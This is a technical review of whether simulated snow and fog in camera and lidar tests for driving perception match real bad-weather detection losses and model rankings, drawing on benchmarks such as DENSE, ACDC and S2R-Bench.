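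Simulators mostly draw falling flakes and leave out settled snow. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (2026) points out this gap in physically based lidar simulations. Tests that omit settled snow would probably under-predict detection losses where it causes most of them. But a white road doesn't make every object harder to detect. It could make a pedestrian in a dark coat easier to find and a white car harder, because it changes how much each contrasts with the road. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, with bare road at 0.30 and snow at 0.80, a coat at 0.10 differs from the road by 0.20 and from the snow by 0.70, while a car at 0.75 differs by 0.45 and 0.05.

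### The snow overlay in the common corruptions

The common corruptions include a snow effect that needs only a photograph, with no distances. An adapted copy of the code in yamle, a Python library, works as follows:

1. It draws a random brightness for every pixel from a normal distribution.
2. It enlarges the middle of this noise, which turns single pixels into blobs.
3. It sets every value below a threshold to zero, so that only the brightest blobs remain as flakes.
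4. It smears the flakes in one random direction to imitate motion.
5. It whitens the photograph.
6. It adds the flakes, then adds them again rotated by 180 degrees.

The five severity levels differ in several settings at once. The table lists the share of noise values that pass the threshold and the weight of the original photograph in the whitening step. The share is calculated without the smoothing that the enlargement causes.

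| Severity | Noise values kept as flakes | Weight of the original photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 16% | 0.65 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.55 |

The amount of snow therefore doesn't rise steadily from step to step.

The whitening behaves unlike real haze. For a grey pixel of brightness g and a weight w, the new brightness is

g′ = w·g + (1 − w)·(1.5g + 0.5)

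At severity 5, the dark coat brightens from 0.10 to 0.35 and the bare road from 0.30 to 0.59. The difference between them grows from 0.20 to 0.245, whereas haze from distant flakes would shrink it. Everything brighter than about 0.63 becomes pure white, so a pale car can merge with the sky behind it. The overlay should therefore make dark objects too easy to see and bright ones too hard, even before it adds any flakes.

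The flakes have a similar fault. Real flakes hide what is behind them, and *WeatherProof* describes this as a mixture,

I = J·(1 − M) + S·M

where J is the clear image, S the brightness of the snow and M the share of the pixel that a flake covers. The overlay adds the flake's brightness to the pixel instead, so the background still shows through unless the sum exceeds white. The whitened photograph may look wintry, but the lane markings are still there and the cars keep their outlines. The overlay also has no ice on the lens and no cloud of loose snow behind a lorry.

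### Flakes in a reconstructed scene

A more physical method gives each flake a position in space. *Simulating Photo-realistic Snow and Fog on Existing Images for Enhanced CNN Training*, by von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann, starts with a photograph and the distance to everything in it. It turns each pixel into a small coloured tile at that pixel's distance, so that the tiles together reproduce the photograph. It then fills a box in front of the camera with flakes, whose number and size depend on the snowfall rate in millimetres of melted water per hour. The flakes are flat in light snow, while in heavy snow they are thick clumps made from three crossed tiles.

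The program imitates motion by moving each flake according to gravity, wind, turbulence and the car's speed, then averaging about 30 intermediate pictures over the exposure. At 50 km/h, a car travels 23 centimetres during the default exposure of 16.7 milliseconds, but only 3 centimetres during the 2 milliseconds that Halder and colleagues used for KITTI. If a tester keeps the default for a camera with a shorter exposure, the streaks will be far too long and too faint.

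The number of flakes is harder to trust. The program divides the mass of snow in a cubic metre by an average flake mass of 0.2 grams, which gives about six flakes per cubic metre at 2.5 mm/h. But a flake of 0.2 grams would melt into a drop 7 millimetres across, while the size formula in the same paper gives an average of 0.66 millimetres. If that formula describes melted flakes, the average mass is about 0.9 milligrams and the same cubic metre holds roughly 1,300 flakes. The 0.2 grams may be a misprint, but if the program used it, the simulated snowfall was far too sparse.

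The formula does describe melted flakes, according to *DenoiseCP-Net* (2025), which uses it for a lidar snow simulation. That simulation multiplies each diameter by a factor between 1 for wet, compact snow and 5 for dry, loose flakes. At a factor of 5, a flake blocks 25 times as much light as it would at its melted diameter. Von Bernuth and colleagues mention no such factor, so their flakes may be too small as well.

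One study tested a detector called Recurrent Rolling Convolution on 468 KITTI photographs with 69 combinations of synthetic snow and fog. The detector's average precision fell from 70.5% without weather to 3.7% under the strongest mixture, a decline the study attributes mainly to the fog. The study plots the intermediate results as a surface but gives no separate figure for snow alone, so the drop to 3.7% is almost no evidence of how falling flakes affect the detector.

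The researchers photographed snowfall over a winter, then added synthetic flakes to pictures from days without any. They adjusted fall speed and crosswind by hand until the synthetic and real snow matched by eye. This resemblance suggests that the flakes' shape and motion are realistic, but the researchers did not run the detector on the real snow photographs. The method adds only falling flakes and does not whiten the ground, cover signs or change a car's outline.

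### Flakes in a lidar beam

For lidar, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, extended the approach of the 2021 fog simulation to separate flakes. Fog contains so many droplets that a smooth average describes it well, whereas a lidar beam may hit one flake or none. The simulation treats each point of a clear scan in turn:

1. For each of the lidar's lasers, it scatters opaque round flakes over a flat plane, with sizes and numbers set by a snowfall rate of up to 2.5 mm/h.
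2. It finds the flakes inside the beam and works out what share of the beam's angle each one blocks. Near flakes can hide farther ones.
3. It calculates an echo for each flake, and one for the object from the light that gets past them.
4. It adds the echoes, each spread over the length of the pulse, and keeps the highest peak.
5. If that peak belongs to the flakes, the point moves to their distance. Otherwise it stays on the object with reduced intensity.

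The strength of an echo is proportional to

ρ · (θ/Θ) / R²

where ρ is reflectivity, θ/Θ the share of the beam that hits the surface and R its distance. Take a 3-millimetre flake 10 metres away, with the reflectivity of 0.9 that Hahner and colleagues use, and a dark car 30 metres away with a reflectivity of 0.1. The beam is 3 centimetres wide at the flake, which blocks 10% of it. The flake's echo comes to 0.0009 and the car's to 0.0001, so the lidar records the flake.

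That outcome depends on the simulation working in a flat plane. In a round beam, the same flake covers only 1% of the area. Its echo drops to 0.00009 and the car's rises to 0.00011, so the point stays on the car. A round beam would contain more flakes than the flat slice, so the simulation's average loss of light could still be right. But the simulation concentrates that loss in fewer, stronger echoes, which may produce too many false points.

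Unlike the fog simulation, this one ties a flake's echo to the sensor's maximum intensity, so dark objects disappear first, as one would expect.

Hahner and colleagues also simulate a wet road, where a film of water reflects part of the pulse forwards, away from the sensor. The program finds the road surface, mixes its dry and wet reflectivities according to the depth of water, and deletes any road point that falls below the noise floor. It assumes the road's texture is 1.2 millimetres deep, so 0.6 millimetres of water gives an equal mix. This is the only one of the three simulators that changes the ground, but its wet road returns fewer points, whereas settled snow should return strong echoes if it reflects roughly as the flakes do. Snow banks, snow on car roofs, ice on the sensor's cover and clouds of loose snow are all missing.

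### Detectors in the real snow of DENSE

The test used 3,916 snowy frames from DENSE, split into light and heavy snowfall with a filter that finds isolated points. A frame counts as light if the filter would remove 10 to 79 points from a 10-metre-long box in front of the car, and as heavy if it would remove more. The split is therefore based on flakes near the car, not snow on the road. The table gives AP in per cent for cars of moderate difficulty up to 80 metres away, averaged over three training runs. The first three columns of scores are for detectors trained only on clear weather.

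| Detector | Clear | Light snowfall | Heavy snowfall | Heavy, trained with simulated snow and wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 45.4 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.8 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 45.2 | 41.3 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| CenterPoint | 44.1 | 40.9 | 38.7 | 40.1 |
| Part-A² | 42.8 | 38.0 | 36.6 | 37.5 |
| SECOND | 42.1 | 37.8 | 36.1 | 37.0 |
| PointRCNN | 41.8 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 37.5 |
| PointPillars | 38.2 | 34.1 | 30.9 | 31.4 |

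The detectors lost 5 to 7 points in heavy snowfall, and between 54% and 77% of that loss already appeared in light snowfall. If flakes near the sensor caused most of the loss, it would probably grow more from light to heavy snowfall. One possible explanation is snow on the ground and on the cars, which can be present in either condition.

Differences in traffic may also explain part of the loss. Over the whole range, SECOND lost 4.3 points in light snowfall, but no more than 3.5 in any single distance band. That can happen if the snowy frames contain a larger share of distant cars, which are harder to detect in any weather. The scores by distance for CenterPoint, also trained on clear weather, show how much the bands differ.

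| Distance | Clear | Light snowfall | Heavy snowfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 m | 71.7 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| 30–50 m | 41.0 | 40.0 | 34.2 |
| 50–80 m | 9.8 | 11.0 | 8.2 |

Most of the score points lost in heavy snowfall are lost close to the car, where a missed vehicle is most dangerous. As a share of the clean score, however, the loss is smaller there, at 11% in the nearest band compared with about 17% beyond it. In light snowfall the score improves in the farthest band, which falling snow is very unlikely to cause.

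Training with simulated snow and wet road recovered between 7% and 37% of the loss in heavy snowfall. Adding the wet road to the simulated flakes contributed little, raising the heavy-snow score for three detectors and lowering it for four. As with the fog simulation, these are gains from training, and the main results include no drop on synthetic snow to compare with the real drop of 5 to 7 points.

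### Camera tests on real snow

In *Time to Shine*, Rothmeier, Huber and Knoll come closer to comparing flakes with whole winter scenes. They trained four detectors to find cars, each time using 512 clear photographs plus 512 additional images, which were more clear photographs, clear photographs with a flake overlay, or scenes that the image generator Midjourney produced from descriptions of bad weather. The table shows AP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, on real snow images from ACDC, BDD100K and a smaller collection of extreme conditions.

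| Further training images | Faster R-CNN | FCOS | RetinaNet | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.537 | 0.419 | 0.396 | 0.248 |
| Clear with flakes | 0.538 | 0.420 | 0.401 | 0.245 |
| Generated snow | 0.561 | 0.420 | 0.419 | 0.258 |
| Generated rain | 0.556 | 0.429 | 0.414 | 0.243 |
| Generated fog | 0.555 | 0.421 | 0.403 | 0.238 |

The flakes made almost no difference, while complete snow scenes helped three of the four detectors. The benefit was specific to snow only for SSD, so snow cover may not explain the other gains. For Faster R-CNN, generated rain and fog gave about four fifths of the gain from snow scenes, and FCOS did best with rain. The flake overlay also appeared on just a quarter of the added images at each pass, and Rothmeier and colleagues suspect that the test photographs show few visible flakes. If so, the small effect of the flakes reflects the test set more than snowfall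 itself.

Their scores also show that a performance drop measured between real clear and real snow images can be badly misleading. All four detectors did better on the real snow images than on the real clear ones. Faster R-CNN, trained on clear photographs, had an AP of 0.537 in snow and 0.430 in clear weather, which at face value would mean that snow improved its AP by 0.107. The snow score was higher because the two sets of images came from different mixtures of datasets.

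ACDC avoids mixing datasets, but the published snow scores rarely come with a clear-weather score. In the later version of *WeatherProof*, five standard segmentation models trained on ACDC score between 56.8% and 76.3% mIoU in snow, each 1 to 5 points lower than in rain. InternImage, one of the five, rises from 72.1% to 80.2% in snow when it also receives an estimate of which kinds of weather the image contains. The snow is the same in both cases, so a simulator tuned to reproduce one version's snow score could be far off for the other. None of these scores separates falling snow from settled snow.

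*WeatherProof* pairs real images of the same scene with and without bad weather in the air. Snow-covered ground is one of its classes, but the ground is the same in both images of a pair, so any drop in score within a pair should come from airborne particles rather than snow cover. InternImage scored 53.0% on the clear images and 43.3% on the bad-weather images, and a second model, ConvNeXt, fell from 48.0% to 40.1%. Both were trained only on the bad-weather images, which may have lowered their scores on clear images and made the drops look smaller.

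Airborne weather alone can thus lower mIoU by 8 to 10 points, but the figures pool rain, fog and snow. They are also a poor guide to driving, because there are no classes for cars or people, and the sky and stone classes account for 91% of the loss for InternImage, though only a third for ConvNeXt. According to the later version, gaps tend to be larger when snow and fog occur together, so a simulator that draws flakes in otherwise clear air also leaves out part of the airborne effect.

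Training on bad-weather images can apparently recover much of such a loss. *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge* (2026) reports 0.69 mIoU on this dataset after training on clear images only, and 0.79 after adding bad-weather images.

### Canadian recordings and newer benchmarks

Two more datasets, the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions data (CADC) and WADS, contain lidar recordings from real winter roads. *Beyond the Snowflakes* cites an analysis by Sun and colleagues in which vehicle detection fell by up to 50% in heavy snow, much more than in DENSE, where the worst-affected detector lost 19% of its clean score. But the analysis pooled CADC and WADS with two other datasets, and each used different lidars. A lidar with fewer or differently spaced beams gives a detector unfamiliar data in any weather, so part of the 50% loss may come from the change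 of sensor. The figure is therefore no better for judging simulated snow than the BDD100K-to-ACDC comparisons are for judging simulated rain.

*ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) also uses CADC. It compares training PV-RCNN on 4,000 scans of real Canadian snow, on 4,000 scans of simulated snow made from KITTI, and on half of each. The paper credits the simulated scans with adding a wider range of positions and distances, and the real ones with tying the detector to how a lidar actually responds to snow. It therefore does not seem to treat the simulated response as a full substitute for the real one, but the experiment tests simulated snow as training data, not as a predictor of real failures.

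For cameras, *WeatherReasonSeg* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes both synthetic and real snow in one benchmark. It tests models that take a written question and mark the object it refers to in an image. The synthetic part adds light, moderate and heavy snow to 2,937 image-question pairs, and the real part has 9,545 pairs made from ACDC's snow images. Across all the synthetic weather, accuracy fell by an average of 15%. The two sets of scores can't be used to calculate a drop ratio, because the real part uses different photographs and questions, and the synthetic severity was set by expert judgement with help from a language model.

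### Separating the loss from flakes and from cover

Even a perfect flake simulator can get a poor drop ratio if the real recordings include snow cover. Suppose a detector scores 60% on a dry, bare road, 54% on the same road under settled snow in clear air, and 50% when snow is also falling. Adding perfect flakes to the bare-road images might lower the score by 4 points. The ratio is then 0.4 if the test is compared with the full real drop of 10 points, which it under-predicts, but 1 if it is compared with only the 4 points that falling snow caused.

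The evidence for this kind of under-prediction is indirect. The DENSE scores fit it because much of the loss appears when few flakes are near the car, though traffic could explain part of that loss. Flake overlays also failed to help in *Time to Shine*, which fits too, but a shortage of visible flakes in the test images could explain that result. Snow can also make people easier to detect, because dark clothing contrasts with white ground. On ACDC, DeepLabv3+ segmented people much better in snow than in fog, so a white background need not be a serious obstacle, at least for a model trained on snowy scenes.

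There is less evidence that synthetic snow over-predicts failures in light snowfall. The snow overlay in the common corruptions bleaches the picture even at its lowest setting, and the confidence of the four detectors that Pettersen and Zhu tested dropped abruptly between 0 and 2.5% synthetic snow. Both results suggest that a little synthetic snow can do too much harm, but neither includes a comparison with real light snowfall. *S2R-Bench* (2025), which has real recordings, reports that existing simulators perform best in light snow, which counts against a general tendency to exaggerate its effects.

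A tester could separate the loss caused by falling flakes from the loss caused by snow cover without simulating the cover. This would mean recording a snow-covered road on a clear day, adding computed flakes to those images and comparing the result with real snowfall on the same road. An easier first check would be to split the DENSE snow scores by whether snow covered the road, and see whether the loss in light snowfall is smaller on bare roads.

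## Do synthetic tests rank models as real weather does?

To help a developer choose between models, a synthetic test only has to rank them correctly. Checking this requires scoring many models in both synthetic and real weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) did this for segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. They scored each model on Cityscapes validation images with the 15 common corruptions, and again on ACDC's real images of fog, rain, snow and night. They set every corruption to severity 3 of 5 because earlier work had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong.

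They calculated the Pearson correlation between the synthetic and real mIoU scores across models. A value of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The last three columns of the table are calculated from these correlations.

| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Shared variance | 95% interval | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
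| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Mean of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 58% | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% | 0.40 to 0.84 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

Shared variance is the square of the correlation, r, and gives the share of the variation in real scores that a straight-line fit on the synthetic scores accounts for. The last column estimates how often the synthetic test would put two randomly chosen models in the same order as their real scores. The estimate is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which assumes the scores are roughly normally distributed. Synthetic fog, at 61%, is only a little better than guessing, which would get 50% right.

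The intervals assume 26 models, the number of combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of a network that extracts features) that the study lists for Cityscapes. Some combinations appear twice in the plots because the researchers ran them at two image sizes, but the two runs are not independent, so each combination counts once. Even 26 overstates the number of independent models, because they come from only seven architectures, including six sizes of SegFormer and five versions of InternImage, and models with the same architecture tend to perform similarly. Counting each architecture only once would widen the interval for snow to between 0.33 and 0.98 and shrink the gap between snow and fog from about 3.2 standard errors to 1.4.

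Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, and even that researchers don't need to capture images of real corruptions. But they warn that the proxy is more reliable for some corruptions than for others. The overall correlation doesn't depend much on the measure. It was slightly higher when they used each model's score on its worst corruption instead of its mean score across corruptions, and between 0.69 and 0.86 with two other measures of accuracy.

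### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation across models shows whether they keep their order, but not how much their scores drop. Suppose three models score 70%, 60% and 50% in real snow and 40%, 30% and 20% in synthetic snow. The correlation is 1, although every synthetic score is 30 points too low. Synthetic scores of 65%, 60% and 55% would also give a correlation of 1, although the gaps between models would be half as large as in real snow. The correlation of 0.867 for snow is therefore not evidence that synthetic snow gives the right failure rate.

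A correlation also depends on how different the models are. The 26 models range from U-Net, published in 2015, to InternImage, from 2023, and almost any sensible test would separate those two. Developers usually compare models that are more alike. If the models' synthetic scores were half as spread out and the scatter around the fitted line stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.867 to about 0.66, and the share of model pairs ranked in the right order would fall from 83% to 73%.

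### Whether better models explain the agreement

Agnihotri and colleagues correlated scores, not drops, and a model's score in bad weather depends partly on its clean score. Take two invented models:

| Model | Clear | Synthetic fog | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| B | 70% | 65% | 60% |

Model A scores higher than model B in both synthetic and real fog. But synthetic fog lowers A's score by 10 points and B's by 5, while real fog lowers A's by 5 and B's by 10, so the synthetic test gives the wrong answer about which model withstands fog better. This may not matter to someone buying a model, because A is the right choice either way. A also has the higher clean score, though, so the buyer could have chosen it without a simulator. A synthetic test is worth running only if it ranks models better than their clean scores do.

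The partial correlation measures that improvement. It is the correlation that remains between synthetic scores s and real scores w after removing what each shares with the clean scores c:

r_sw·c = (r_sw − r_sc·r_wc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_wc²))

Agnihotri and colleagues do not report the two correlations with the clean score. If both were 0.8, the partial correlation would be 0.63 for snow and 0.33 for the mean of all corruptions. If both were 0.9, the partial correlation for snow would fall to 0.30. Correlations of 0.8 or 0.9 with the clean score are possible. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, reports a positive correlation between segmentation models' clean scores and their worst scores under the corruptions, though it calls the relation strong in one place and only "some correlation" in another.

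The weak correlation for fog is evidence that the clean score doesn't explain everything. If the clean score correlated at 0.8 with both fog scores, that alone would tend to produce a correlation of 0.64 between them, well above the observed 0.349. So at least one of the two fog tests probably ranks the models quite differently from the clean test.

ACDC's different streets and camera also affect the real scores. A model with a stronger backbone may cope better with these differences, as well as with bad weather, noise, blur and compression. Most of the 15 corruptions are unrelated to weather, so the correlation of 0.759 for their mean seems to reflect general robustness more than realistic synthetic weather.

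### Why frost predicts real fog better than fog does

The frost corruption lays a partly transparent picture of frost over the photograph. Models' scores on it follow their scores in real fog more closely than their scores on the fog corruption do, even though frost does not imitate fog. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that frost and fog may look similar to a model. Alternatively, frost may just be a good test of general robustness. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, cautions that two corruptions can affect models in similar ways through different failure mechanisms.

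The difference between the frost and fog correlations may be partly due to chance. They are 1.6 standard errors apart in a rough test that treats them as independent. A proper test would also use the correlation between frost and fog scores, and could show a clearer difference. Still, the frost result suggests that noise in the real scores doesn't fully explain the weak fog correlation, because that noise would have weakened the frost correlation too.

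The fog correlation of 0.349 may be low because the synthetic fog ignores distance, or because its severity doesn't match that of the real fog. ACDC has no visibility measurements, so nobody can say which visibility severity 3 should represent. If severity 3 is mild, a model's score on the synthetic fog is almost its clean score, and the 0.349 mainly shows that clean scores predict performance in real fog poorly. Agnihotri and colleagues say they did not compute correlations at other severities. A mismatch in severity won't necessarily change how models rank, but it will if one model copes best with thin fog and another with thick fog.

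Synthetic snow raises the same doubt as frost. Agnihotri and colleagues point out that its images look different from real snow to a person, and its optics are wrong in the ways described in the previous section. One check would be to correlate the synthetic snow scores with scores on real fog, rain and night. If those correlations were also near 0.87, the match with real snow would not be specific to snow. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* reports a strong correlation between synthetic snow and ACDC without restricting ACDC to its snow images. That would be consistent with a match that isn't specific to snow, but the paper may be describing the same snow-to-snow comparison.

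The low figure for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes pictures brighter, not darker. None of the 15 corruptions is rain, so the study offers no evidence on whether synthetic rain ranks models correctly. Agnihotri and colleagues also did not test fog computed from distance, and they leave depth-based corruptions to future work. Their low fog correlation is therefore evidence against the fog in the common corruptions, but not necessarily against fog made with Koschmieder's equation.

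### What a re-analysis would need

To control for the clean score, a re-analysis would need to run every model through the three-image comparison described earlier for ACDC (clear, clear with synthetic weather, and real bad weather). This would also keep the city and camera the same.

Correlating the two drops directly would overstate their agreement, because both are measured from the same clean score. If a model's clean score is two points too high by chance, both of its drops are two points too large. Splitting the clear images into two halves, one for each drop, avoids this. The partial correlation removes too little of the clean score's influence when that score is noisy.

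To have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.4, a study needs about 48 independent models, almost twice as many as Agnihotri and colleagues listed. It should also report the correlation within each family of models, because a ranking that only separates old architectures from new ones would be of little use to a developer.

### The debate in image classification

Image classification researchers, whose models name the main object in a photograph, had debated the same issue five years earlier. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models trained for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They argued that comparisons should control for clean accuracy. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% on a harder test set and another from 90% to 76%. The second model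 still scores higher, but it loses almost three times as much accuracy.

Their solution was a measure called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the harder one, and β is the accuracy expected on the harder test from a model with that standard score. β comes from a line fitted to 78 models that had no special training for robustness. A model above the line is more robust than expected from its accuracy on the standard test.

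Among the other models, including those trained to be robust, effective robustness to image corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. The correlation was 0.24, or about 6% of shared variance. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to synthetic changes does not imply robustness to natural ones.

This result is limited evidence about weather. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs, not foggy or snowy ones, so there was no particular reason to expect synthetic fog to predict performance on it. Clean accuracy also predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly, which left little variation for any corruption to explain. Taori and colleagues found that some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to certain natural changes better than the average over all corruptions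 did. But training on those corruptions did not make models substantially more robust to the natural changes.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed the general conclusion with a more direct comparison in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They collected 1,000 photographs that were blurred when taken, and compared ten models' errors on them with their errors on four kinds of synthetic blur. Four of the ten models show the pattern. AugMix and DeepAugment are methods that distort the training images.

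| Model | Error, clean | Error, synthetic blur | Error, real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| With AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| With DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| With both | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |

Across all ten models, the correlation between synthetic and real blur works out at 0.87, the same as for snow in the ACDC study. The model trained with both methods had the best result. Clean accuracy can't explain this, because that model did slightly worse than plain ResNet-50 on clean images. Its error was lower by 20 points on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur, so a tester relying on synthetic blur would have picked the right model but overestimated its advantage almost threefold.

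Hendrycks and colleagues called their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, but the real images behind that claim cover only blur. In their tests on photographs of shopfronts, error roughly doubled when the shops were in France instead of North America, and none of the training methods they tried helped much. The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Taori and colleagues also found that training with DeepAugment and AugMix gave real gains on paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Synthetic corruptions seem more likely to predict the effects of changes in texture and sharpness than of changes in place. Testing a model trained on Cityscapes on ACDC involves both kinds of change.

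Later work left the question open. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) selected groups of six corruptions that predicted performance better than the standard corruptions did on three natural test sets, but worse on ImageNetV2. *Non-adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Methods for Computer Vision* (2023), a survey, agrees with Taori and colleagues that success on synthetic benchmarks does not guarantee robustness to real changes. For segmentation, *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) reports that images from a generative model can help compare how robust models are in real conditions, especially when those conditions differ greatly from the training data. This supports using synthetic images to rank models, but it is not evidence for any particular method of computing fog or snow.

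### Detectors and models from 2025 and 2026

The ACDC comparison has no clear counterpart for object detectors, because each recent detector study has only half of the data such a comparison needs. The detector part of *SemSegBench & DetecBench* tests 61 detectors, but none in real bad weather. It found a strong correlation between clean and corrupted scores, so controlling for the clean score would matter at least as much for detectors as for segmentation models.

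The same benchmark illustrates the difference between ranking and failure rate. The detectors' mean scores under the common corruptions correlated strongly with their mean scores under 3D corruptions, which take distance into account. Yet nearly all the detectors failed almost completely in the 3D fog, which the correlation alone would not reveal. A test in which every detector scores close to zero also can't rank them.

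*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tests newer detectors, including YOLOv11 and RT-DETR. Their scores fell steadily and in similar ways as the synthetic corruptions became more severe. If newer detectors do decline in parallel, ranking them on corrupted images would give much the same order as ranking them on clean ones, but this study has no real-weather results for comparison either.

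Mahin and colleagues tested five detectors on real fog, rain, snow and night. Adding synthetic weather to their clear BDD100K test images would make it possible to compare the rankings, but five detectors are too few to measure the agreement precisely. Even a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Small test sets add to the problem by making the detectors' scores noisier. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives Foggy Driving, with its 101 images, as an example of how little real data exists for detection in bad weather. If half of the variation in real scores between detectors were noise, even a perfect synthetic test would reach a correlation of only about 0.71.

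Matching synthetic weather to real photographs does not by itself show that synthetic tests rank models as real weather does. *CrowdCC* required each severity of synthetic rain and snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real images on two measures of appearance, but it states that this does not check whether rankings carry over to real weather.

Models trained on synthetic weather need a separate check. Agnihotri and colleagues used models trained on ordinary Cityscapes images, so their correlations don't cover models trained on the kind of fog used to test them. Such models can rise in the synthetic ranking without improving on real roads. This happened with the fog-trained detectors in the Clear2Fog experiments.

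## Do synthetic failure rates match real ones?

To check whether synthetic weather gives the right failure rate, a tester needs a detector's scores on clean data, in synthetic bad weather and in real bad weather. *S2R-Bench* contains all three for snow and fog, based on recordings from one vehicle around Beijing.

### The data, simulators and detectors in S2R-Bench

The team drove about 700 kilometres between December 2023 and January 2024. Their car carried a camera, a lidar and two "4D" radars, which measure height and speed as well as direction and distance. The benchmark has three parts:

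- The clean set comes from normal weather.
- The real set includes 2,206 frames in light snow, 1,198 in moderate snow and 1,604 in fog, along with recordings of tunnels, glare, blurred images and bumpy roads.
- The simulated set consists of clean sequences with computed versions of the same conditions. It keeps the clean labels.

The simulations came from four published toolkits: 3D_Corruptions_AD, MultiCorrupt, Robo3D and RoboDepth. RoboDepth alters only images. The team simulated fog in the point clouds with Robo3D's method, which places droplets irregularly around the sensor. The lidar scores in fog are identical for the three toolkits that alter point clouds, so they count as one result.

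The team trained three detectors on the clean set. SMOKE estimates 3D bounding boxes from a single photograph, PointPillars estimates them from lidar or radar points, and Focals Conv combines points with images. The scores below are average precision (AP), in per cent, for cars of medium difficulty.

*S2R-Bench* calls a simulation good if the detector's score in it is within 30% of its score in real weather. This criterion compares the two scores directly, not how far each drops from the detector's score in clear weather.

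### Drop ratios for the camera detector

SMOKE's score on clean images, which is needed to calculate its losses, was almost certainly 38.78. SMOKE scored exactly that on Robo3D's images in every condition, which suggests that Robo3D had not changed them. It also scored 38.78 with the other three toolkits under spatial misalignment, a fault that the team simulated by moving only the lidar points.

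With 38.78 as the clean score and Robo3D left out, the results are as follows. Drop ratios are in brackets.

| Test of SMOKE | Light snow | Moderate snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real weather | 25.22 | 9.09 | 7.90 |
| 3D_Corruptions_AD | 21.81 (1.25) | 15.35 (0.79) | 29.89 (0.29) |
| MultiCorrupt | 31.42 (0.54) | 22.38 (0.55) | 22.69 (0.52) |
| RoboDepth | 23.06 (1.16) | 16.41 (0.75) | 30.59 (0.27) |

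Taken at face value, the results suggest that synthetic fog degrades perception between a quarter and a half as much as real fog. Synthetic moderate snow degrades it between a half and four fifths as much as real moderate snow, and synthetic light snow ranges from about half as much as real light snow to a quarter more.

*S2R-Bench* likewise concludes that the simulators do best in light snow and worst in fog, where even the closest simulated score is 187% above the real one. But its criterion is more lenient than the drop ratio. MultiCorrupt's light snow causes little more than half of the real loss, yet it passes because its score is 25% above the real one. For a detector with a clean score of 38.78, a simulator that changed nothing would pass whenever the real score was above 29.8.

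### A detector that has almost stopped working

The score of 9.09 in moderate snow is one eleventh of 100, probably because of how AP was calculated. An older method averages precision at 11 levels of recall, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, using the best precision the detector reaches at that recall or higher. If the detector's most confident box is correct, its precision at 0% recall counts as 100%. If it also finds fewer than a tenth of the cars, its precision at the other ten levels counts as zero, and its AP is 9.09%.

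Other scores in *S2R-Bench* support this explanation. Values of 4.55, 3.03 and 2.27 recur among the weakest results, and the same formula gives them when the best precision is a half, a third and a quarter, respectively.

In real moderate snow, SMOKE therefore probably found fewer than one car in ten at any confidence threshold. It did no better in fog, where its score of 7.90 means that the 11 precision values add up to 0.87, so at any threshold low enough to find a tenth of the cars, more than half of its boxes would have been false.

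Heavier weather can hardly lower a score this low. If the real snow had been twice as dense, SMOKE would have scored between 0 and about 9, and the ratio for 3D_Corruptions_AD would have stayed between 0.60 and 0.79. So the ratio could be 0.79 even if the simulated snow were much too light.

### Differences between the clean and the snowy scenes

The ratios also depend on the assumption that SMOKE would have scored 38.78 on the snowy and foggy roads in clear weather. Results from the other sensors make this doubtful. Their clean scores can be inferred in the same way, from values that recur wherever a toolkit seems to have left the data unchanged.

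| Detector and sensor | Clean | Real light snow | Real moderate snow | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMOKE, camera | 38.78 | 25.22 | 9.09 | 7.90 |
| PointPillars, lidar | 33.20 | 54.05 | 58.23 | 37.63 |
| PointPillars, Arbe radar | 28.89 | 32.57 | 44.05 | 8.99 |
| PointPillars, Oculli radar | 21.77 | 25.09 | 16.94 | 2.73 |

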